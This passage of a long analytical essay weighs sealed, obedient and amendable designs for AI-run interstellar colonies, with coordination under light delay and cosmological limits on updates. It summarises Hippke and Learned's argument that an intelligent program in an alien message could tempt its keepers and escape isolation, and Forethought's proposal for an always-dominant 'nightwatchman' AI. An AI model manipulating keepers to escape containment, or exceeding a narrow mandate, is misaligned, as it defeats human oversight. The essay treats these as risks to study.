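Even a perfectly obedient colony stays coordinated only with whoever controls the transmitter. The senders at home also learn, modify themselves and compete for power throughout the update window. If home had a one in 100,000 chance each year of going badly wrong, the chance over 5,000 years would be about 5%. Over 505,000 years it would be more than 99%. Whoever took over would probably take the private key too, so their orders would reach the colonies with valid signatures.

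What counts as going wrong can also be unclear. Home may discover that its founders were mistaken about which beings deserve protection, and send signed instructions to abandon something in the colony's original memory. A takeover at home could produce the same kind of instructions, so the colony could have trouble telling the two apart.

Obedience also makes failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 colonies receive no updates, and each has an independent 10% chance of going wrong. About 100 of them will, and the other 900 will survive as examples or rivals. If all 1,000 instead obey a home that has a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected number of failures is still 100, but now there is a 10% chance of losing every colony. (The colonies without updates would also fail together if the cause were a mistake in the memory they all carried from launch.)

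Home can reduce the risk of honest mistakes by testing each update on its nearest colony before sending it farther. If that colony is ten light-years away, the result arrives about 20 years after transmission, a small part of a 5,000-year window. Such a test would catch a Phobos 1 error. It would be less likely to catch a change of goals that took centuries to show, and it would not help if whoever had captured home wanted the harmful result.

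### Messages from strangers

A telescope that receives updates from home may also pick up messages from other senders. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could be certain of making a complex alien message safe. People can study a short text or a simple picture on paper, but a long message would probably need a computer, and displaying or decompressing it may mean running the sender's code. Earlier writers had suggested using an isolated machine. Hippke and Learned reply that if the message contains an intelligent program, people have to talk to it to learn anything, and it can offer them things they badly want, such as a cure for a sick child. They argue that if the program has some chance of escape in every period, it will eventually get out.

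That last step is too strong. If the chance of escape shrinks quickly enough, or the keepers end the experiment, the total risk can stay well below certainty. But the weaker claim that the risk is never zero is enough to support their title. They also think the risk is very small and the likely benefit very large, so only someone unwilling to take any risk would have to destroy such a message. They strongly encourage people to read it.

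If home signs its updates, a colony can check each incoming message with a fixed calculation, without executing any of it, and delete whatever home did not sign. People on Earth could not do this with an alien message. The check blocks messages from strangers as long as the key is safe, though the colony also loses anything useful in them. It does not protect the colony from home, whose most valuable update is likely to be a more capable mind. To install one, the colony must run a program that it may not be intelligent enough to understand, sent by people it can no longer question. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to send aliens only plain text, images and the like, and never code. Home could likewise send only explanations for the colony to check and apply itself, but then the colony would not get the new mind.

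### Sealed, obedient and amendable colonies

Builders can choose among three broad designs. A sealed colony runs on the memory it launched with and installs nothing from outside. An obedient colony installs every update with a valid signature. An amendable colony accepts signed changes to everything except a fixed core. The comparison below assumes that each design works as intended.

| | Sealed | Obedient | Amendable |
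|---|---|---|---|
| Launch instructions were wrong | The error stays unless the colony corrects it alone | Home can correct it once the receiver works | Home can correct it outside the core; an error in the core stays |
| Home later goes wrong | No effect | Every listening colony goes wrong too | Home can do whatever harm the core permits |
| A thief has the key | No effect | The thief controls every listening colony | The thief controls everything outside the core |
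| Home falls silent | No effect | The colony keeps its last version and may wait for orders | The core contains a rule for carrying on |
| Home makes a discovery | The colony never gets it | The colony installs it | The colony installs it if the core allows |

None of the designs prevents goal drift inside the colony, and an obedient or amendable colony that drifts can stop listening.

The choice between them depends on how likely the launch instructions are to be wrong compared with home. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious error in the launch instructions, and a home that stays good has an even chance of finding and fixing any error it is able to change. Suppose also that a quarter of such errors lie in the amendable colony's core, and that a corrupt home has a one in four chance of getting something disastrous past that core. If *h* is the chance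 that home goes wrong while colonies still listen, the chances that a colony ends badly are

sealed: 0.2

obedient: 0.1 + 0.9*h*

amendable: 0.125 + 0.275*h*

On these numbers, obedience is safest if *h* is below 4%, the amendable design is safest between 4% and about 27%, and a sealed memory is safest above that. Nobody can estimate any of the inputs well. The calculation also leaves out drift in the colony and the value of new discoveries, which is a reason to accept updates. But it shows why builders have more reason to accept updates if they launch in a hurry with poorly tested instructions, and more reason to seal the memory if they expect trouble at home.

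The amendable design looks good here partly because the example assumes its core stops three-quarters of a corrupt home's attempts. Building a core that effective would be difficult. Adding rules to the core blocks more harm, but also makes it more likely that the core contains a mistake nobody can ever correct, such as a definition of "person" that leaves out some of the beings the colony will meet.

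It is also hard to decide what the protected core should include. The Viking engineers were trying to change how the lander charged its batteries, and they lost the use of its antenna. A protected core should have included at least the antenna program and a regular reset like Voyager 2's. With intelligent machines, harmless-looking changes can have wider effects. New plans for a factory might include a controller with goals of its own, and a core too simple to learn may be unable to detect this.

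Builders could allow changes to the core after a long delay. If home had to repeat an amendment without contradiction for 1,000 years, a faction that held the transmitter for a century could not rewrite the colonies' goals. But the delay would start only when a colony's receiver began working, because the colony would have no way to know how long home had been repeating the message before then. If the colony started launching its own probes after about a century, as in "Succession", the probes it launched over the next nine centuries would carry the old core, including any mistake the amendment was meant to fix.

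## How can colonies act together when messages take years?

Colonies also have to deal with one another, and most have a neighbour much closer than home. Suppose colonies A and B are 100 light-years apart. In year 0, A sees a swarm of runaway probes taking apart a nearby planet. Each colony could hide, by shutting down everything that gives off a signal, or fight. Either response works if both choose it, but if one fights while the other hides, the swarm destroys them both.

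A cannot warn B before B could see the swarm, because the swarm's light travels straight to B and no message that goes by way of A can take a shorter path. The same is true of any danger that gives off light, so B can always see it within 100 years of A seeing it. A warning helps only if B might miss or misjudge the swarm with its own telescopes.

The table lists five ways to coordinate, in order of how much messaging they need, with waiting times calculated for this example.

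| Method | Messages needed | When A can act | When B can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored plan, triggered by local evidence | None | Year 0 | Year 100 |
| Action on dates fixed before launch, a century apart | None | The next date, at most 100 years away | The same date |
| Predicting what a copy will do | None | Year 0 | Year 100 |
| Separate records that merge later | One, with no reply | Year 0, on its own record | Any time, on its own record, which includes A's sighting from year 100 |
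| Agreement by exchange of messages | At least two | Year 200, when B's reply arrives | Year 200, without knowing whether its reply arrived |

### Plans and dates stored before launch

The simplest method is to give every probe the same conditional plan, such as "if you see a swarm like this, hide". A hides in year 0, and B hides in year 100, when the light from the swarm reaches it. The gap may not matter, because a swarm flying at a tenth of the speed of light would need 1,000 years to get from A to B. If the colonies have to start at the same time, the plan can have each one calculate when the light will have reached both and start then. A would wait until year 100, and it still wouldn't have to send a message.

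Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain why such plans are so useful. They call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can have common knowledge because they belong to the same community, as licensed drivers do of what a red light means. Computers can have it through information that somebody "inserted into" them before they joined the network. Onboard memory gives colonies common knowledge in the same way, as long as nothing has altered it since.

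A stored plan covers only the dangers its builders foresaw, and it depends on both colonies seeing the evidence. If a dust cloud blocks B's view of the swarm, only A will hide.

Acting on fixed dates avoids the second problem. For example, every colony could fall silent for the first year of each century to listen for swarms and make itself harder to find. Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even if no message has arrived. But an action that depends only on the date can't respond to what A saw in year 0.

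The colonies also need a shared definition of the date. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (Lee, Bateni and colleagues, 2021) notes that, under relativity, the order of distant events depends on the observer's motion. If A's star moves towards B's at 20 km per second, the two colonies' definitions of "now" differ by about 2.4 days over 100 light-years. The builders can remove this ambiguity by choosing one standard before launch, such as the frame in which the cosmic microwave background looks equally warm in every direction. Clock errors would remain, but if the clocks agree to within an hour, the colonies will act within an hour of each other, which is close enough for most purposes.

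### Predicting a copy

If both colonies run the same mind, A can also deal with a danger that nobody foresaw. In year 0, A predicts what B will decide when the swarm's light reaches it in year 100, and does the same thing immediately.

Some writers on the long-term future have proposed this as a way to keep a civilisation united when its parts are too far apart to talk. They assume that a mind is a computation, that engineers can copy it with any precision they like, and that a computation gives the same result wherever it runs. They also assume unforgeable signatures, so that B could honour a deal A had made with aliens. The builders could put copies of home's leaders into the same offices in the colony. Alternatively, the colony could choose its own leaders, and each side could take simulations of the other's leaders to consult after they part.

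In the swarm example, A only has to predict B correctly, because both colonies want to make the same choice. The reasoning is more controversial if each would rather leave the fighting to the other. A might decide to fight because B, its copy, will reason the same way, so if A refuses, nobody will fight. But A's choice doesn't cause B's, and philosophers disagree about whether A should treat the link between their choices as a reason to fight.

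The method also fails if the colonies have different evidence. Suppose each colony has a 90% chance of judging correctly whether the swarm is too strong to fight, and their errors are independent. The same program will then give the two colonies different answers 18% of the time. A could prevent this by ignoring any evidence that B won't have, but A is right next to the swarm and would be discarding the best view of it.

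The copies may also diverge as their goals drift, and even a fresh simulation of B's leader is 100 years out of date when it reaches A. By then the leader may have died or lost power, leaving A to coordinate with someone who no longer makes decisions. The proposed remedies are to exchange new simulations regularly or to freeze the leaders' values and decision methods. Freezing these only for leaders could leave citizens with rulers whose values they no longer share, while freezing them for everyone would end moral and political change. A milder version freezes only a short constitution, like the fixed core of an amendable colony, but the colonies could then predict each other only on the matters it covers.

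### Records that each colony edits alone

Some joint work requires only that the colonies end up with the same information. Each colony can keep its own copy of a record, edit it without waiting, and merge the other's edits when they arrive. Lee and colleagues explain that this works smoothly if the order of the edits makes no difference. For example, a catalogue of swarm sightings ends up the same whether A's sighting or B's is added first.

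The sequence of edits does matter when an edit replaces something, such as a standing order to hide or fight. The usual solution is to date every edit and keep the latest, with a rule for breaking ties. Suppose A writes "hide" in year 0 and B independently writes "fight" in year 50. A will hear of B's order in year 150 and adopt it, so the records will match again, but the two colonies will have followed opposite orders for a century.

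Computer networks on Earth can also deliver a reply before the message it answers, which Lee and colleagues illustrate with a bulletin board. Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he has been found, and Joe replies that this is good news. Someone who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second post will think he is glad the boy is missing. This is less likely between stars. If every colony broadcasts directly to all the others at light speed, a reply can't overtake the original message, for the same reason that A's warning can't overtake the swarm's light. The confusion can then arise only if a transmission is late or goes missing.

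Colonies cannot always keep their records matching and keep answering requests when the links between them fail. The computer scientist Eric Brewer suggested this limit for networks in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They call a record consistent if it behaves as though a single machine were handling every request, one at a time, and available if every request that reaches a working machine gets an answer. They assume the network may lose any number of messages.

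In the proof, the link between A and B is down when A changes the standing order from "fight" to "hide". Later, a machine at B asks what the order is. B has received nothing, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which the order is still "fight". B must either answer "fight", which is now wrong, or not answer.

Clocks help when the link is working, but they don't remove this dilemma. If message times are known, a colony can use its clock to detect an overdue reply. In Gilbert and Lynch's scheme, it waits for twice the message time plus a little for processing, which is just over 200 years here. If no reply has arrived by then, it treats a message as lost and uses the last value it received.

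A link that is merely slow does not count as broken. Gilbert and Lynch set no deadline for an answer, so a colony that replies after 200 years is still available in their sense. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) warns against reading too much into the theorem, and proposes measuring how much a delay in the network slows each operation. Lee and colleagues offer a formula for this. In the simplest case it is

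waiting time = message time − tolerated disagreement

and the waiting time is never less than zero. If A and B tolerate no disagreement about the standing order, each has to wait 100 years before answering a question about it, in case an earlier change is still on its way. If they tolerate 30 years of disagreement, they wait 70 years. If they tolerate 100, they can answer at once.

### Why messages never bring certainty

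Exchanging messages until both sides agree is the slowest method, and it can never guarantee joint action if messages can be lost. The standard proof uses a puzzle the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy between them, and they will win only if they attack together. Their messenger takes an hour to cross the valley, and the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will.

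The first general sends a messenger to tell the second to attack at dawn. The first can't tell whether the message has arrived, so the second sends the messenger back with a receipt. The second then can't tell whether the receipt has arrived, so he needs the first to confirm it.

Halpern and Moses prove that this never ends. Suppose some procedure guaranteed a joint attack once *k* + 1 messages had arrived. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it got through. Since both generals attack if either does, the other would have to attack even if that message never came. So *k* messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes each earlier message until none are left. But without any messages, the second general has never heard of the plan, so no such procedure can exist. The generals never attack, even if every message gets through. They can't even guarantee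 that if one attacks, the other will do so eventually.

For A and B, ten messages would take 1,000 years, and whoever sent the tenth would still be unsure of it.

The result holds only under certain conditions, and colonies can avoid some of them. If every message were certain to arrive after an exactly known delay, the fact that A had sent a warning would become common knowledge when the warning was due to arrive. The delay between stars is easy to predict, so lost messages are the main difficulty.

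The generals also insist on certainty. If A sends its warning six times and each transmission has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that B misses all six is one in a million. So A can announce that it will fight in year 100 and then do so without waiting for a reply.

Six transmissions give less assurance if an enemy can choose which ones to block. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) study this case in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*, assuming that the enemy cannot read the messages. In the procedure they analyse, one side picks a random number from 1 to *R* and includes it in its messages. Over *R* rounds, each side counts how many layers of confirmation it has received, and it attacks only if its count reaches the random number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the sides disagree only if their counts differ and the random number equals the higher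 one. The chance of this is at most 1 in *R*, and they prove that no procedure can guarantee better odds. Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds, or 10,000 years for A and B.

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* notes that the puzzle assumes the generals have no plan of attack to begin with, and this condition matters most for colonies. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Colonies can therefore get common knowledge only from onboard memory and the clock. Every colony can learn of a new danger from a light-speed update, but none can be certain that the others received it.

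Conditional plans only partly avoid this problem, because B might miss the swarm's light just as it might miss a message. Only acting on a fixed date avoids it completely, and even then each colony has to rely on the other still working.

### Should every colony carry the same memory?

Identical memory makes colonies predictable to each other, but it also gives them the same flaws. Suppose only one response works against a given swarm, and a colony's memory has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one. If colonies A and B have the same memory and the same evidence, they will both be right 90% of the time and both wrong 10% of the time. If different teams designed the colonies' memories and the errors are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, and they will choose different responses 18% of the time.

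Whether identical memory or separate designs work better depends on the danger. If the colonies survive only when both choose correctly, they fail 10% of the time with identical memory and 19% with separate designs. If each colony's survival depends only on its own choice, both are lost 10% of the time with identical memory and only 1% with separate designs.

An intelligent enemy makes identical memory riskier. If the swarm captures A's memory, it can search for a flaw it can exploit in every colony. It can also run A's mind to predict what B will do, just as A does.

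The usual objection to diversity is that different colonies are more likely to fight one another. They may want different things from the same stars, and they can't negotiate quickly. A colony that can't predict its neighbour also has more reason to arm itself. Some writers fear that the branches of a civilisation would stop seeing each other as kin and go to war. Others think galaxy-wide dangers require a government to be in place before settlement begins.

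Colonies with identical minds can still fight. If two colonies each want the star between them for themselves, their identical goals bring them into conflict. To prevent this, the shared goal has to be about the civilisation as a whole, or the shared memory has to contain a rule for dividing the stars.

The builders can get some of the benefit of diversity and still keep colonies predictable by putting the diversity inside each colony. Every probe could carry the same three separately designed programs for choosing a response, and follow the majority. If each program is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, and colonies with the same evidence will still make the same choice. Programs from a single civilisation would probably share some mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. The colonies could also differ in anything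 that doesn't affect joint action, such as how they build their factories.

### Which tasks need messages?

According to the computer science paper *Keeping CALM* (2019), machines can do a task consistently without coordinating if the task is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to earlier conclusions but never overturn them. Otherwise they need to coordinate. For example, "At least one colony has seen a swarm" is a monotonic conclusion, because no later report can make it false. But a report still on its way could overturn "No colony has seen a swarm", so a colony can be sure of that only after hearing from all the others, and even then only as of the dates of their reports.

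Deleting data is hard for the same reason. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives the example of distributed garbage collection, in which a network frees memory that none of its machines still uses. Similarly, before colony A destroyed the last copy of an old archive, it would have to ask whether B still needed it and wait 200 years for the answer.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the test to tasks with more than one acceptable outcome. One example is an election in which three voters each cast one ballot they can't change. Suppose the voters are A, B and home, which is 5,000 light-years away. A votes to hide in year 0, and B does the same when it sees the swarm in year 100. B knows the result at once, and A knows it in year 200. Neither has to wait for home, since its ballot can't change the majority. If A and B disagree, home's ballot decides the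 result, but home learns of the swarm around year 5,000 and its ballot arrives around year 10,000.

A and B might prefer to close the vote early. Hellerstein calls such a decision a commitment, because it rules out results that are still possible. Colonies normally have to coordinate before making one, in case another colony acts on a result that it rules out. But he shows that they don't need to if only one participant is allowed to make the commitment. The builders could therefore store a rule that the colony nearest to a danger chooses the response. A would then decide in year 0 to hide, and no other colony could make a conflicting choice. B would still have to learn or predict A's choice.

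Colonies that share a common memory can respond to foreseen dangers they can all see, act on fixed dates, and decide who is in charge of what without exchanging messages. They need one-way messages to share evidence or inventions that only one of them has. They need replies to settle a choice that no single colony has the right to make, or to get rid of something that others may still be using. An archive can wait 200 years for a reply, but a colony facing a swarm probably can't, so the builders should decide before launch who will choose between hiding and fighting.

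## How far can updates reach, and what must be settled before launch?

Colonies 100 light-years apart can exchange messages indefinitely, but the expansion of the universe eventually carries colonies billions of light-years from home out of reach. A civilisation that settles such distant galaxies therefore has a deadline for every update, after which it can't correct errors in the colonies' onboard memory.

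### Why light sent today has a limited range

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, *a*, which equals 1 today and will equal 2 when the distances between far-apart galaxies have doubled. Comoving distance divides out this growth, so two galaxies that only drift apart with the expansion stay at the same comoving distance. In a short time d*t*, light covers a comoving distance of *c* d*t*/*a*, which shrinks as *a* grows. Adding up these steps from today to the infinite future gives

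*R*_max = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*) ≈ 16.6 billion light-years

The sum is finite only because the expansion is speeding up. In a universe containing only matter, the expansion would slow down, and *The expanding universe* (2017) explains that light from any distance would eventually arrive. In our universe, light that leaves today covers half of the 16.6 billion light-years in its first 12 billion years, half of the remainder in the next 12 billion, and so on, never reaching the full distance. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this limit the event horizon.

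Contact with distant galaxies ends because light has only a finite comoving distance left to cover. A common explanation is that these galaxies recede faster than light. *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon* gives roughly this account, describing two objects that cease to communicate after their relative speed reaches the speed of light. But speed alone does not decide the matter, since astronomers already observe galaxies that recede faster than light, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* points out.

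The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region within 16.6 billion light-years the affectable universe. It makes up less than 5% of the volume we can observe, and most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph lie outside it. We see these galaxies by light that left them long ago, but nothing we send now will ever reach them. This limit depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeping its present strength. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the limit could disappear.

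### Olson's distance budget

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the 16.6 billion light-years as a budget. Every stage of a mission uses up the comoving distance that light could have covered in the same time. A message to a colony at distance *R* uses up *R*. A probe that travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light takes 1/*v* times as long, so its flight uses up *R*/*v*. If the new colony and home then exchange *n* messages, one after another, and the last arrives just as the budget runs out,

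*R*/*v* + *nR* = *R*_max

Solving for the distance gives

*Rₙ* = *vR*_max / (1 + *vn*)

Olson calls *n* the degree of conversation. With *n* = 0, the formula gives *vR*_max, the farthest any probe can get. With *n* = 1, it gives the farthest colony that can still tell home it has landed, and with *n* = 2, the farthest that can also get an answer. For probes travelling at half the speed of light, these distances are 8.3, 5.5 and 4.2 billion light-years.

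Volume grows as the cube of distance, so the share of all colonies that can exchange at least *n* messages is

(*Rₙ*/*R*₀)³ = 1 / (1 + *vn*)³

For *n* = 1, the share of colonies that can ever signal home falls to one half when (1 + *v*)³ = 2, or *v* ≈ 0.26. If a civilisation expands faster than that, most of its colonies will never be able to signal home, and the share that can't approaches seven-eighths as *v* approaches the speed of light. Faster expansion still increases the number of colonies that can. An expansion at 0.99*c* would have about 27 times as many colonies able to signal home as one at 0.2*c*, but they would be a much smaller share of the total.

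None of this applies within the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours), because gravity holds the group together against the expansion. A colony anywhere in our galaxy can keep receiving updates for as long as home sends them. Outside the group, expansion limits the number of messages, but the limit is high for nearby galaxies. By Olson's figures, a colony in NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light-years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with us. The number falls to about 1,510 for the nearest separate group of galaxies, at 11 million light-years, and to about 70 for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million. The same formula gives about 330 for one of the 50-million-light-year jumps in "Succession".

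Olson assumes that the frontier moves at a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses the same travel equation to model how self-replicating probes might spread between galaxies. Constant speed suits colonization in short hops, where each colony launches fresh probes at full speed. A single probe that coasts for billions of years loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, because the expansion of the universe carries them along in the direction it is travelling. A probe launched at 0.99*c* and left to coast would get only about 14.3 billion light-years, and a sphere of that radius holds 64% of the affectable universe, compared with the 97% that hopping would reach. (This calculation and those in the next two sections use Olson's cosmology but are not his.) Launching at 0.9999*c* would restore nearly all the lost range.

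A high fan-out means few generations of copying, but probes must be very fast to reach the farthest galaxies directly from home. Slower probes can reach them by hopping from galaxy to galaxy, which takes many more generations.

### How long home can go on sending corrections

Olson's formula follows messages that begin at the colony, but an update begins at home and needs no reply. If home waits until an amount *u* of the budget has gone before sending one, the update can travel only

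*R* = *R*_max − *u*

The farthest colonies lie at *vR*_max, so updates from home can no longer reach them once *u* exceeds (1 − *v*)*R*_max. The table compares that deadline with the share of colonies that can send anything back. The budget is a distance, so the last column gives the deadline in years after launch.

| Speed of expansion | Share of affectable universe settled | Colonies able to signal home | Colonies able to signal home and get a reply | Budget gone at the deadline for the farthest colonies | Deadline in years |
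|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2*c* | 0.8% | 58% | 36% | 13.3 billion light-years | 28 billion |
| 0.5*c* | 12.5% | 30% | 12.5% | 8.3 billion light-years | 12 billion |
| 0.8*c* | 51% | 17% | 6% | 3.3 billion light-years | 3.8 billion |
| 0.99*c* | 97% | 13% | 4% | 0.17 billion light-years | 170 million |

At 0.99*c*, 87% of colonies can never send a message home, but updates sent from home up to 170 million years after launch could still reach all of them. Nearer colonies stay reachable for much longer. An update sent 4 billion years after launch could still reach half of the eventual colonies, and one sent after 10 billion years could reach 18%.

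These deadlines are the latest physics allows, and practical ones would come sooner. An update sent today to a colony 15 billion light-years away would take about 40 billion years to arrive. By then the expansion would have stretched the signal elevenfold, so a broadcast that took a year to send would take eleven years to receive, and each photon would arrive with an eleventh of its original energy. Relays in the galaxies along the way could boost the signal but could not extend the deadline, since no relay can pass a message on faster than light. Cargo would have to leave earlier than a signal. A second probe launched later at the same speed could never reach the farthest colonies, because the first could only just reach them.

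A correction also has to overtake the frontier. If home sends it after *u* of the budget has gone, it catches up with the outgoing probes at a distance of

*R* = *uv* / (1 − *v*)

Colonies closer than the catch-up distance land and work with the old instructions for a while before the correction arrives. Those farther out receive it by the time they land. At 0.99*c*, the catch-up distance is 99 times *u*. If home notices a mistake within 1,000 years, the correction catches up within 99,000 light-years, before any probe has reached another large galaxy. If home needs 100 million years to notice, the correction catches up 9.9 billion light-years out, and about a fifth of all colonies will have landed with the mistake.

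Testing on the nearest colony also works between galaxies, as long as faults show up soon after landing. A probe to NGC 300 at 0.99*c* lands after about 6 million years, and its report reaches home 6 million years later. If the report shows a fault, a correction sent from home overtakes the frontier at about 1.2 billion light-years, before 99.96% of the eventual colonies have been founded. But if a change of goals took 100 million years to become visible in NGC 300, it would already have had time to develop elsewhere, and the correction would reach about 31% of colonies only after they had landed. If the change took more than about 154 million years to become visible, the farthest colonies would never receive the correction.

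### What has to be right in memory

A colony can use an update only if its memory already includes instructions to build a receiver and specifies which key to trust. The memory must also specify what to do if no update arrives.

The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off every colony outside the Local Group from home, so even an obedient or amendable colony will become a sealed one. The senders can calculate each cutoff in advance. For a colony 10 billion light-years away, nothing sent from home more than 8.6 billion years from now can ever arrive. The colony would receive ever slower and fainter transmissions, and home would appear to approach that moment without reaching it. A rule that a colony takes charge of itself once transmissions stop might therefore never clearly apply, so the builders would do better to set a date. The senders also have to choose the final instructions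 well before each cutoff.

Most colonies will have to handle local surprises without consulting home. Suppose a colony discovers a kind of mind that the colony's makers never imagined, and its instructions don't cover whether to protect such a mind. At 0.99*c*, only 4% of colonies could describe the discovery to home and receive an answer. The others would have to rely on general principles in memory, or on answers that home had sent to other colonies.

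Colonies that have lost contact with home could still consult their neighbours. A colony that travelled at 0.99*c* to a site 12 billion light-years from home would arrive with 4.5 billion light-years of the budget left. That is too little for a message to reach home, but enough for about 450 messages to and from a colony 10 million light-years away. Home can therefore give groups of neighbouring colonies a procedure for settling questions together after they lose contact with it.

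Rules about further expansion also have to be on board, because a colony's own probes leave home's reach sooner than the colony does. If home wants expansion to stop at some distance, or each new probe to carry certain safeguards, the parent colony has to enforce this when it launches the probes.

*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes putting nearly all the enforcement on board. Each probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anything else in the colony. It would enforce a short universal code against seizing other people's resources, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, but would otherwise leave the inhabitants to govern themselves. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman.

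The nightwatchmen would also all receive updates from home if a legitimate vote added a new prohibition or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe. Forethought notes that distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive such messages, but expects few to be necessary, since scientists will probably have identified the dangers before the probes leave. If that is right, the nightwatchmen's memory at launch is nearly sufficient. But if important dangers remain undiscovered for billions of years, nightwatchmen in colonies beyond reach will have no record of them.

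Forethought sets out several serious weaknesses in the proposal. A bad code could become permanent. A bug shared by every nightwatchman would endanger all the colonies, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Nobody can guarantee this today, and the guarantee would need to be unusually good because the AI must remain stronger than everyone around it for billions of years.

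### What a year's delay costs

Getting the memory right takes time, and delaying launch puts some galaxies out of reach. The affectable universe loses about one light-year of comoving radius every year, so its volume shrinks by 3 parts in 16.6 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. At Kipping's round figure of one galaxy per hundred cubic megaparsecs, the affectable universe contains about 5.5 billion galaxies, and one becomes unreachable each year.

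The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of loss "astronomical waste" in 2003. He was thinking mainly of stars whose energy radiates into empty space when it could be supporting people, and less of disappearing galaxies. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, every year of delay loses an enormous number of them. Bostrom still concluded that such a person should care more about safety than speed, because lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

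One rough estimate, from an online debate about deliberation and space settlement, is that waiting loses a total of one billionth of the future's value per year. This is about five times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach, so it also allows for some loss from the fuel that stars waste. It agrees with Bostrom's comparison, since ten million years at this rate comes to 1%. On this estimate, a thirty-year pause would lose 0.000003% of the future's value, and a thousand-year pause 0.0001%.

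Writers who favour deliberation weigh these small drawbacks against the danger of spreading a moral mistake. *For A Deep Reflection* says that past societies would of course have done terrible things if they had settled space without careful thought. Slave-owning societies, for example, might have taken slavery to other stars. *The most important thing we'll ever do* similarly says that present-day societies probably have moral blind spots, which space settlement could reproduce on a vast scale. The argument needs only a small chance that more thought before launch would reveal a mistake, even if nobody yet knows what it is.

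The thinking might not take long, either. In the same online debate, the person who gave the one-in-a-billion estimate guessed that minds running on mature computers could deliberate about a million times faster than biological people, finishing a thousand years of discussion in about nine hours. If biological people have to take part themselves, the discussion will last years or decades, which is still far shorter than the flight.

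The estimate leaves out two possible losses from waiting that could be much larger. First, the home civilisation might destroy itself before it launches anything. If the chance of that is one in 100,000 each year, the expected loss is 10,000 times the loss from a year's delay. Second, if one group pauses alone, rivals could take every galaxy it wanted, even though a thousand-year pause may make almost no difference to civilisation as a whole. Forethought worries that a race for galaxies would also waste resources, because each side would burn more energy to get its probes slightly closer to the speed of light. Aliens might be competitors too, and Olson's calculation leaves them out. These risks are strong reasons to want an agreement among everyone able to launch, but weaker reasons to launch first.

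### Do more colonies mean more ways to destroy everything?

The usual case for settling space quickly is that a disaster on one planet cannot kill people on others. Some writers on the long-term future argue that this stops being true once a civilisation is powerful enough to cause disasters that spread. Their main example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if somebody pushed a small region into a more stable one, a bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether this can happen, but Forethought reports Damon Binder's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that it could be triggered deliberately. Other examples are hostile self-replicating machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact.

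Each new settlement is a refuge from local disasters but also another place where a disaster that spreads could begin. In a simple model from the debate, each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and survivors can always resettle lost planets. With one planet, the civilisation has about a 10% chance per century of ending. With six, the risk falls to about seven in a million. Beyond six the risk rises, reaching about 63% with a million planets.

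Neither punishment nor a radio warning can stop a bubble that expands at light speed, so onboard memory has to contain the means of prevention from the start. In an invented example with 100 billion star systems, keeping the total risk of such a bubble below 1% per century would require each system's risk to be less than one in ten trillion over the same period. The example illustrates the argument for having government in place before settlement begins.

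Critics of the argument reply that space may favour defenders, because an attacker aiming from light-years away has to predict where the target will be, and the target can dodge at random. If that is right, hostile machines could wreck individual systems without threatening all of them, though dodging would not help against vacuum decay. Critics also reply that most of the universal disasters on the list may be physically impossible. A third reply is that a civilisation could send AI monitors with the settlers, which is essentially Forethought's plan. Critics who make this reply accept the argument's main conclusion, because the monitors would have to be ready before the first probes left.

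The strongest objection is that the model treats every star system as an independent gamble, although colonies with the same memory would tend to make the same choices. If the shared design never triggers vacuum decay in one system, it may never do so in 100 billion. A sequel to the original argument accepts this point and suggests that civilisations might also reach the same moral conclusions, so that none would want to take the risk. It proposes sending the colonies' AIs regular briefings about new dangers, but warns that the centre issuing them could become a single point of failure. Goal drift weakens the objection over time because it makes the colonies' gambles more independent.

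The sequel also considers capping the resources any one civilisation may control, so that nobody has enough energy to start a disaster. The cap would need an enforcer with more resources than anybody else, which brings back the problem of trusting the enforcer. Another option is to settle distant systems only with machines that collect energy and have no independent power.

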